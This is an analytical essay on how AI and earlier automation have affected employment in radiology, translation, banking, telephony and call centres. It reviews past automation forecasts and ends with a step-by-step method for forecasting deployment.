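Use has grown since 2023. The coronary software gained a permanent billing code in 2024. HeartFlow, which sells it, stated in its 2025 filing to go public that doctors had used it for 132,000 patients worldwide in 2024. Wu and colleagues found about half as many claims over more than five years, but they counted only American claims.

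Billing codes miss much of the use of image-reading software. The standard American code for a screening mammogram now includes computer-aided detection "when performed", so a claim looks the same whether or not the clinic used it. Some clinics charge women directly for an AI reading, which produces no insurance claim. Insurers often pay hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient, so software that checks an inpatient's brain scan for a stroke may not appear separately on the claim either. Tools that a hospital builds for itself, like the Mayo Clinic program that measures kidney volume, usually have no code.

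Surveys capture some of this hidden use. Works in Progress cites one from 2024 in which 48% of radiologists used AI in their practice. The number of claims can still be low, because a radiologist who uses one tool once a week counts as a user. Computer-aided detection would have looked like a great success by both measures, but neither shows how much of the work the software does or whether it improves care.

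### Accuracy at new hospitals

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a mammography program made by Google, where several of them work, to see how well such software performs at new sites.

Researchers first ran the software on mammograms that five British screening services took in 2015 and 2016. For all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94%, compared with 95%. It also flagged a quarter of the mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers.

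Kelly and colleagues then estimated the effect of replacing the second reader. People would do 46% fewer ordinary readings, but 60% more of the extra readings that settle disagreements. Because these extra readings take longer, total reading time would fall by only 32%. MASAI's 44% saving is also measured in readings, not hours, so the percentage of time saved may have been different.

In 2023 the researchers ran the software at 12 London sites without showing its results to the people making the decisions. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. In real use, the software would have sent many more healthy women's mammograms for extra readings.

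By a standard measure, the software still ranked suspicious mammograms above normal ones as well as it had on the old images. But the researchers had set its threshold for recommending a recall using mammograms from 2016. Equipment may have been one reason the threshold no longer worked. In the earlier study, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's older model.

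After about two weeks, the researchers raised the software's threshold. The recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other, still above the human readers' 4.7% at both. Raising the threshold can also make the software miss more cancers, and the test was too small to tell whether it did here. The test included only 73 cancers that screening had detected, and recall and detection rates varied widely from week to week.

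## Employment in occupations exposed to automation

Chinese translation companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks without any human work, and have people edit machine output for about 40%. Yet about 6.87 million people in China work in translation, and the number is growing by 0.9% a year. Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, gave these figures in June 2026 (樊 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). Peng has a professional interest in showing that translators have a future, but the figures are consistent with each other.

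The number of workers in an occupation depends on three quantities. If customers want Q cases a year, machines do a share a of them alone, and each worker handles h of the rest, the occupation employs

Q × (1 − a) / h

people. Suppose that 1,000 workers in an invented occupation each handle 100 cases a year. If machines take over 30% of the cases while demand grows from 100,000 to 143,000, the occupation still employs 1,000 people. It would also employ 1,000 if nobody had ever built the machines. A head count therefore cannot show what share of the work machines do. Demand changes Q, assistive systems raise h, and a law that makes a person review every case keeps a at zero.

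Hampole and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2023, AI reduced employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations by about 3% relative to the least exposed occupations in the same firm. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed many people in these exposed occupations, so the occupations' share of American employment rose slightly. Food preparation workers lost share even though AI could do few of their tasks, because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly.

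### Radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the decade since Hinton's remark, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

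Pay and vacancies are more informative about demand for radiologists than the head count. Radiologists take so long to train that their number changes slowly even when demand shifts. If hospitals had begun to need far fewer of them, pay and vacancies would probably have fallen well before the head count did.

Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each radiologist has to read more scans every year while the payment per scan keeps falling. Some of the rise in radiologists' pay therefore comes from doing more work. Americans have also grown older, and more of them have health insurance. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that AI has made imaging cheaper and faster, but this can explain only part of the growth in caseloads, since insurers had received few claims for AI readings by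 2023.

The earlier switch from film to digital images is better evidence that demand for scans rises when they become easier to read. American hospitals made the switch in the 2000s, which let radiologists read more scans in a day. Digital images also reached the ordering doctors sooner, which made scans more useful. Works in Progress reports that imaging per patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hospitals were also buying faster scanners in those years, so the switch probably does not account for all of that growth.

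Radiologists also have legal protection. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. For patients in these programs, this keeps *a* close to zero however good the software gets. Rising demand can explain why radiologists' pay rose by 9% in a year and why hospitals struggle to fill posts, but the payment rule cannot.

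Still, autonomous software could have cancelled this growth in jobs by taking over just 9% of radiologists' work, since as many radiologists as there were in 2016 could have done the rest at today's pace. With thousands of posts empty, the first result would probably have been fewer vacancies rather than layoffs. Radiologists are doing well because of demand, and more scans still mean more work for them because of the law and the software's remaining weaknesses. Software hardly ever reads scans alone in American hospitals, so radiologists' prosperity is weak evidence about what happens when it does.

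Herpfer argues that the job will not disappear until AI can do all of its tasks. The occupation may last that long, but the number of people in it could fall much sooner. In the elasticity calculation, software that freed 36% of a radiologist's day reduced employment by a fifth when demand was inelastic.

### Translators

Translators have much less legal protection, and the public has had free machine translation since 1997. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economic historians at Oxford, estimated its effect on translators' jobs in a 2025 study. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its translation service as a phone app in 2010, and measured adoption by how much people in each market searched Google for Google Translate. Employment of translators and interpreters grew more slowly where adoption was higher.

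Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, reports that each 1% rise in machine translation use was associated with a 0.7 percentage point fall in employment growth. In an essay for the discussion forum Convoco, Frey puts the total at about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise expected. Most of these jobs were never created, since the occupation kept growing for much of that period.

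This correlation could have other causes. For example, people might turn to free software in cities where translation agencies were already closing. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use machine translation but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. The method relies only on the differences in use that this factor explains. They also ran placebo regressions, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both checks supported the main result, although no test can prove that an instrument affects jobs only through the use of machine translation.

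The study also found that machine translation reduced employers' demand for skills in all five languages it examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). This also affects people who are not translators, such as bilingual salespeople who used to be hired partly because they could write to customers abroad. Frey reports smaller declines in IT and engineering, where he thinks employers still need people who can handle complicated conversations in another language.

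Bureau Works, which sells translation software, objects that Google searches show what ordinary people do, whereas large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts with agencies. The company has an interest in the matter, and an inaccurate measure of adoption would usually hide an effect instead of creating one. But the objection weakens the claim that local use of the app caused translators to lose their jobs. Translators can also work for clients anywhere, so if a company in Denver stops using a translator in Boston, the study records the lost work in the wrong city. The total of 28,000 also depends on the assumption that the missing jobs did not move to places where people used the app less.

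Lightcast's earlier *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) appears to conflict with the study. It reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job advertisements for language professionals. Both could be right, since the number might have risen without the apps.

Freelance platforms allow a more direct test because they record each transaction. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* used Google's introduction of neural translation as a natural experiment. On one large platform, translation transactions fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and standardised work fell more than creative work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites a similar study by Yilmaz and colleagues that found a 13% to 20% fall in routine translation. *AI and Jobs* (2023) reports that translators on another platform accepted 9% fewer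 jobs after the release of ChatGPT, relative to a control group of construction designers.

Translators' pay began slipping relative to the average for all workers about ten years before their numbers fell markedly. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of American translators and interpreters almost stopped growing around 2010, and that their relative pay peaked at about the same time. The number of translators fell markedly only in the five years before the article appeared in June 2026. By then their share of American employment was almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wage was consistently below the national average for the first time. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short summary of the Oxford study, reports that wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered, but wages can recover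 in dollars while still falling behind those of other workers.

The Financial Times figures cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the newspaper that a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. At the lower rate, a translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

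Many experienced translators refuse to check machine translations, and less skilled people take their place. Some companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output. The first change may encourage the second, since a company has less reason to pay for a check when the people doing it are hurried and inexperienced.

Machine translation that can work alone only on easy texts can also lower pay for hard ones, because the translators who used to do the easy texts now compete for the rest. In China, standard rates have fallen to between 150 and 200 yuan per thousand characters, and some offers are as low as 30 or 40, according to 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026). The article's 2017 figure of 350 to 500 yuan exaggerates the fall, because it was one company's price for high-end work. That company's founder now specialises in medicine and can charge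 8,000 yuan for a day of interpreting, up from 3,500. Beginners do much worse, because clients want experienced translators and the cheap assignments that used to provide experience now pay almost nothing.

Working conditions can also get worse without any change in employment. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, describes heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout among interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions.

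### Bank tellers

In 1969 Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine at a branch on Long Island. There were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and eventually about 400,000. The economist James Bessen collected employment figures from scattered sources and found that the number of bank tellers held steady and even rose slightly over the same period. According to Conversable Economist, a blog that summarised his 2015 article *Toil and Technology*, Bessen gives two reasons. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches, and tellers spent less time handling cash and more time solving customers' financial problems.

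Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 at the counter. The average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40% between 1988 and 2004.

With only 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks would have needed 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The figures cover different periods and only some of the branches, so they do not contradict Bessen, but they suggest that the number of tellers came close to falling. Banks had another reason to open branches, because many states relaxed their limits on them in the 1980s and 1990s. Without those changes, cash machines might well have reduced the number of tellers.

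Bessen's example of bank tellers stopped being true just as it became popular. The United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Oks attributes the decline to mobile banking. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, where tellers could sell them other services. Banking apps gave customers little reason to visit. The number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009, and Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

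Branch closures account for only part of the decline. The number of tellers halved, so the branches that stayed open must also have lost about a third of theirs. This is consistent with Oks's explanation, since visits fell at those branches too. It is harder to explain why the decline did not start earlier, when many Americans already banked online from a computer. One of Oks's readers suggested that phone apps reached people who had never switched to online banking, and that banks could sell services through app notifications, as they had through tellers.

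Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing things makes their tasks unnecessary, and rarely when a machine takes over those tasks within the old arrangement. The HPV test fits this conclusion well because it made most smear reading unnecessary, but the case of telephone operators does not fit it.

### Telephone and elevator operators

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Automatic switches made the same connections when callers dialled the number. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic switching as its example of a technology that applies to nearly all of an occupation's tasks.

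Liu and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation between 1850 and 2010. A language model wrote the task descriptions, so the ones for early occupations may be unreliable. Employment tended to fall in occupations whose tasks resembled the new patents on average. Among occupations with the same average resemblance, employment grew more or shrank less where the resemblance was concentrated in a few tasks. Hampole and colleagues found the same pattern for AI, although the two studies share several authors and the same model.

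The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied telephone operators by comparing cities that changed to automatic switching at different times. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, converted it city by city over decades, but the change in each city was abrupt and eliminated most of the operators' jobs. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found work in offices and services instead. The operators who had lost their jobs did worse, and ten years later were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working.

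This partly fits the claim about narrow niches. The first automatic exchanges handled a small share of the country's calls, in clearly bounded areas. But within those areas they took over nearly all the local work at once, so the niche's narrowness nationally did not protect operators in converted cities. Operators also got little warning from the national head count, because it combined cities that had lost most of their operators with cities that had lost none.

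The elevator operator is an even clearer case of wholesale replacement. The job was little more than moving the car and opening the doors, and push buttons let passengers do both. Bessen traced the occupations in the 1950 US census and concluded that elevator operator was the only one to disappear mainly because of automation.

That makes wholesale replacement look extremely rare, but Bessen counts an occupation as surviving even if only a few people still work in it. Some telephone operators and many bank tellers still do. Telegraph operators disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams, and Bessen does not count that as automation. By the same reasoning, the loss of every bank teller to mobile banking would not count either. These distinctions matter little to a worker deciding whether to train for a job.

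### Young workers

The best recent data on AI and employment come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

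Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The young workers' losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

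Firms made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay did not change. For translators, pay fell first. This is probably because an employer can stop hiring more easily than it can cut salaries, whereas a translation agency can offer freelancers a lower rate on the next assignment.

Liu and colleagues found that over the twentieth century, employment losses from broad exposure to earlier technologies grew steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what beginners have, and makes knowledge gained from experience more valuable.

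Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, and in the new version Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, perhaps because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

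Two findings support their explanation. The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date is a little awkward for the explanation, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and any decline that began earlier must have had another cause.

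### Call centres

Customer service is one of the exposed occupations in which employment fell among young workers but not older ones. Hinton expects complete replacement there, and overall employment has started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. This is far from a collapse, but the change of direction is unlikely to be chance.

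The Philippines is an exception to the trend. Its outsourcing industry, which includes call centres and other office services, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Revelio Labs found that the worldwide decline began in rich countries, so work may be moving abroad while machines take over some of it.

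AI may even be helping call centre work move between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. When eBay began translating its listings automatically about a decade ago, exports through the site rose by 17.5%. Software that reduces work for translators in one country could therefore create call centre jobs in another. Even in the Philippines, however, entry-level openings are scarce.

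## How past forecasts fared and how to forecast deployment

Famous failures such as Hinton's cannot show how often forecasts of replacement fail. Forecasts that cover many occupations at once are fairer evidence, because the forecaster has to make every prediction before anyone knows which occupations will shrink.

### The 47% estimate

Frey, who later co-wrote the study of Google Translate and translators' jobs, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2013 with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher. According to Epoch AI, they asked AI researchers whether machines could soon do all the work of 70 occupations. They then scored the rest using nine features, which covered manual skill, creativity and social skill. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations that scored above 70%, which Frey and Osborne called high risk.

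The scores describe what machines could technically do, without accounting for how employers would use them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that they also apply to whole occupations. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues started from the same scores but added a survey in which workers reported the tasks they did. They found that only 9% of jobs were at high risk across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both estimates rest on the same opinions about AI, so most of the drop from 47% to 9% probably comes from looking at tasks rather than whole occupations.

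### Employment in supposedly vulnerable occupations

Many readers took the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a test of that interpretation in 2022. Losing 47% of jobs in 20 years would mean losing roughly a quarter each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and those occupations accounted for 9% of all jobs at the start.

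The article also followed 28 occupations that prominent books and papers on automation had used as examples. It compared the results with the bureau's own projections from 2008, so readers can check the forecasts of both groups.

| Occupation | Change projected for 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 | Change projected for 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% | +20% |
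| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% | −2% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% | +2% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% | −11% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% | −9% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% | −14% |
| The examples as a group | +7.8% | +7.5% | +1.6% |
| All occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% | +3.7% |

As a group, the supposedly vulnerable occupations grew slightly faster than the average occupation. The bureau's projection for the group was very accurate only because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. For the 26 occupations with complete figures, the projections were off by an average of 15 percentage points.

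Even the steep declines were mostly not the ones that writers on automation had in mind. The bureau attributes the fall in telemarketing mainly to caller ID and "do not call" registries, and the fall in programming mainly to offshoring. The number of maids and housekeeping cleaners fell by only 0.3% between 2008 and 2018, although robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002. One author claimed that tax software did the jobs of "hundreds of thousands" of tax preparers, but the occupation never had 100,000 members.

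Between 1999 and 2018 the United States lost 90% of its remaining telephone operators and 80% of its typists. But the jobs lost in all the occupations that shrank by more than 45% made up only 3.8% of all US jobs in 1999. Most of the largest losses came from technologies that were already decades old.

These results predate language models, and projections based on past trends can miss a turning point. The bureau expected the number of translators to grow by a fifth between 2019 and 2029, but the number has fallen markedly since about 2021.

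### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers are a more direct source of forecasts about capability. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time between 2040 and 2050.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, in the latest of a series of surveys, and published the results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each outcome by the dates below.

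| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Slow deployment should not explain the gap between the two dates, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every occupation too, so the dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless attributes the gap to deployment, describing the automation of all occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

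Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but the wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of difficulties they did not consider when asked about "every task". Other changes in wording also had large effects. The typical forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

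The survey's answers also contradict one another. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Planners should not treat either 2047 or 2116 as the date of any particular event.

Forecasts about single tasks are easier to score. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. The date for translation was about right for ordinary texts, and language models could write a good school essay several years before 2026. Driverless trucks now run commercially, but only on limited routes. Writers on automation have usually predicted job losses too early, even though researchers have sometimes predicted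 that AI would gain abilities later than it did.

A newer panel was similarly cautious. In April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, their median date was 2050. The definition required AI to outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

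Forecasters' short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

### Exposure compared with use

Estimates of occupational exposure also describe capability. One widely used estimate is that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most text-based tasks between 88% and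 97% of the time by 2030, though only to a minimally acceptable standard.

Use has grown much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but the executives used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Executives may not know how much their staff use AI, and use has probably grown since the survey, but the share of firms that use AI is still a poor measure of how much work it does.

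Few workers report losing a job to AI so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6% said they had found a job that AI created. The 3% figure may be too low because the poll left out people who lost a job and had not found another. It may also be too high because some people may blame AI for a dismissal that had other causes.

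Expectations of AI depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American workers with staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude and published the survey. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of the workers, thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Anthropic's staff know the technology better, but their work also suits it unusually well. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of other Americans said a task took at most a quarter of the usual time. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, which is a reason not to generalise from programmers to everybody else.

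### Adding liability to exposure

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to close part of this gap by scoring risk as well as feasibility. They divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities. Four language models rated how well AI could do each activity, from 0 to 3, and how much harm a failure could cause, from 1 for a minor inefficiency to 5 for injury or death. Gao and Huang then converted each pair of ratings into an automation index between 0 and 1.

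| Feasibility | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 (lawsuits) | Risk 5 (injury or death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task gets the index of its least automatable activity, an idea borrowed from Kremer's O-ring model. If four of a task's five activities score 1 and the other scores 0, the task scores 0, although the average would be 0.8. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' indices, weighted by the tasks' importance.

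Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, scored 0.6 or more. Data scientists came first at 0.71, followed by editors and mathematicians. This nearly reverses Frey and Osborne's assumption that creative work would be hard to automate. More than half of all occupations scored below 0.3, including oral surgeons, roofers and dishwashers. Economists ranked clerical workers, assemblers and machine operators near the bottom for expected job growth to 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Typists and data entry clerks are also among Gao and Huang's ten most exposed occupations, so the two lists overlap on at least some office work.

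Gao and Huang describe the index as a measure of relative vulnerability, because they chose values such as 0.3 and 0.7 by judgement. The ranking barely changed when they loosened or tightened the penalties, but that check cannot show whether the penalties are realistic. The finding that dangerous work is safe from automation follows largely from the rule that scores such work as zero.

That rule is already wrong in some niches. A missed cancer can kill, yet laboratories in England let machines release negative HPV results on their own. The index gives an activity a single rating, but regulators have allowed machines to handle the safer cases within an activity. Gao and Huang are right to include liability, but forecasters of deployment have to assess it for groups of cases.

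### A forecasting procedure

The evidence from medicine, translation and trading suggests forecasting in six steps:

1. List the tasks, with the share of time each takes. Include the work that connects them. Narayanan, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*, suspects that the parts of a job that are hardest to automate are at the boundaries between its tasks, where a list can easily miss them.
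2. Find cases that can be separated. Someone must be able to write down the boundary in advance, or the machine must recognise the cases it should leave to people. Estimate how common the easy cases are in each setting, since the same chest X-ray software can clear far more images in a family practice than in a hospital.
3. Apply the cost threshold. Check whether the labour saved on those cases exceeds the cost of the software and its extra errors at the volume that a typical site handles.
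4. Give dates for permission and payment. As Works in Progress reports, regulators and medical insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover fully autonomous radiology software. Treat approval to sell it, permission to use it and payment as separate events.
5. Estimate adoption among the organisations that have permission, as a share of cases and not of organisations.
6. Estimate demand. Work out how many more cases customers will want at the new price, and only then forecast employment.

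Records of use are better evidence for the fifth step than benchmark scores. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project recently made a similar change. They predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Their model used to rely on the length of software task that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how long the gain in speed (the speed-up minus one) takes to double. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today, a gain of 0.5. If the gain doubled every year, they would be twice as fast after one year and five times as fast after three. The method still assumes that the trend will continue.

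### Autonomous mammography as an example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know what share of European screening mammograms will go unread by any person in 2032. All the numbers in this example are invented. Programmes responsible for 30% of mammograms permit software to clear them alone. Half of the sites in those programmes adopt it, and the software clears half of the scans at each site. The share that no person reads is

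0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

The software is good enough to clear half of all mammograms, but it clears fewer than one in 13. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Low value | High value | Unread share at low value | Unread share at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes that permit it | 10% | 60% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Sites that adopt it | 25% | 80% | 3.8% | 12% |
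| Scans that it clears | 30% | 70% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| All three | | | 0.75% | 34% |

Permission matters most here because it is the least certain, so a forecaster would learn more by asking screening authorities about their plans than by studying another accuracy test.

The range from 0.75% to 34% is too wide if the three estimates are independent, because they are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If each range also has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 80% range for the result is about 1.6% to 16%. But the estimates may well be linked, which would make extreme results more likely. For example, a shortage of radiologists could lead a country to permit the software, its clinics to adopt it and each clinic to clear more scans.

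The calculation also assumes that adopting sites are of average size, but they would probably be larger because of the cost threshold. If the adopting half of sites handled 80% of the scans, the result would be 12%.

Adoption also depends on the alternatives. Where two radiologists read each mammogram, autonomous software saves two readings for each one it clears. It usually saves only one in a programme that works like the MASAI trial, where assistive software already sends most mammograms to a single radiologist. Successful assistive software can therefore weaken the case for autonomous software.

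The last step is to estimate demand. Authorities invite women for screening by age, so cheaper reading does not automatically produce more mammograms. But if authorities used the savings to invite 8% more women, radiologists would have as many mammograms to read as before. Even if they invited no more women, the effect on the occupation would be small. If screening mammograms took up a tenth of radiologists' working time, not reading 7.5% of them would save less than 1% of their total working time.

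Nobody has tested this procedure on a large set of past forecasts. It also has a known weakness, because it starts from the tasks people do now. A forecaster who applied it to cervical smears in 2000 might have predicted AutoPap's share quite well and still missed the HPV test. Forecasters should also ask, as the pathologist William Tench did, whether something else could serve the same purpose as the task.

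### Whether general-purpose AI breaks the pattern

Most of the systems in this history did one thing each. METEO translated weather bulletins, and TAUM-AVIATION needed an expensive new dictionary for each new subject. A general-purpose model can attempt a new task at little extra cost, so its developer can spread the fixed costs over thousands of tasks. Svanberg and colleagues' estimates for vision software suggest that far more work is worth automating when firms share one system. Mertens and colleagues found little evidence that models' abilities jump suddenly in narrow groups of tasks, and much more evidence that they improve steadily across many.

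AI agents have recently become much better at completing whole projects. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Infobae reported from a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. This use is not a small niche, since programming is one of the main tasks of a well-paid occupation.

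Radiology may also be a misleading guide to other work. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, picked ten AI radiology products at random and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had an American billing code, and that code covered only use alongside human work. Some malpractice insurers also exclude harm caused by AI. Most programmers, designers and copywriters are not protected by similar legal, billing or insurance barriers.

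A reader of West's post objected that hospitals, not patients, would be the ones to replace radiologists, and that the law may be strict because the software is not yet good enough. West replied that what matters is whether the user has a licence, and accepted that the products are probably no more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses. But West called that a very high bar, since businesses may not supply even glasses until a licensed optometrist has examined the patient. Second Thoughts also gives regulation less weight, suspecting that radiologists keep their jobs mainly because few hospitals use AI heavily and because people still do better at work that nobody has studied.

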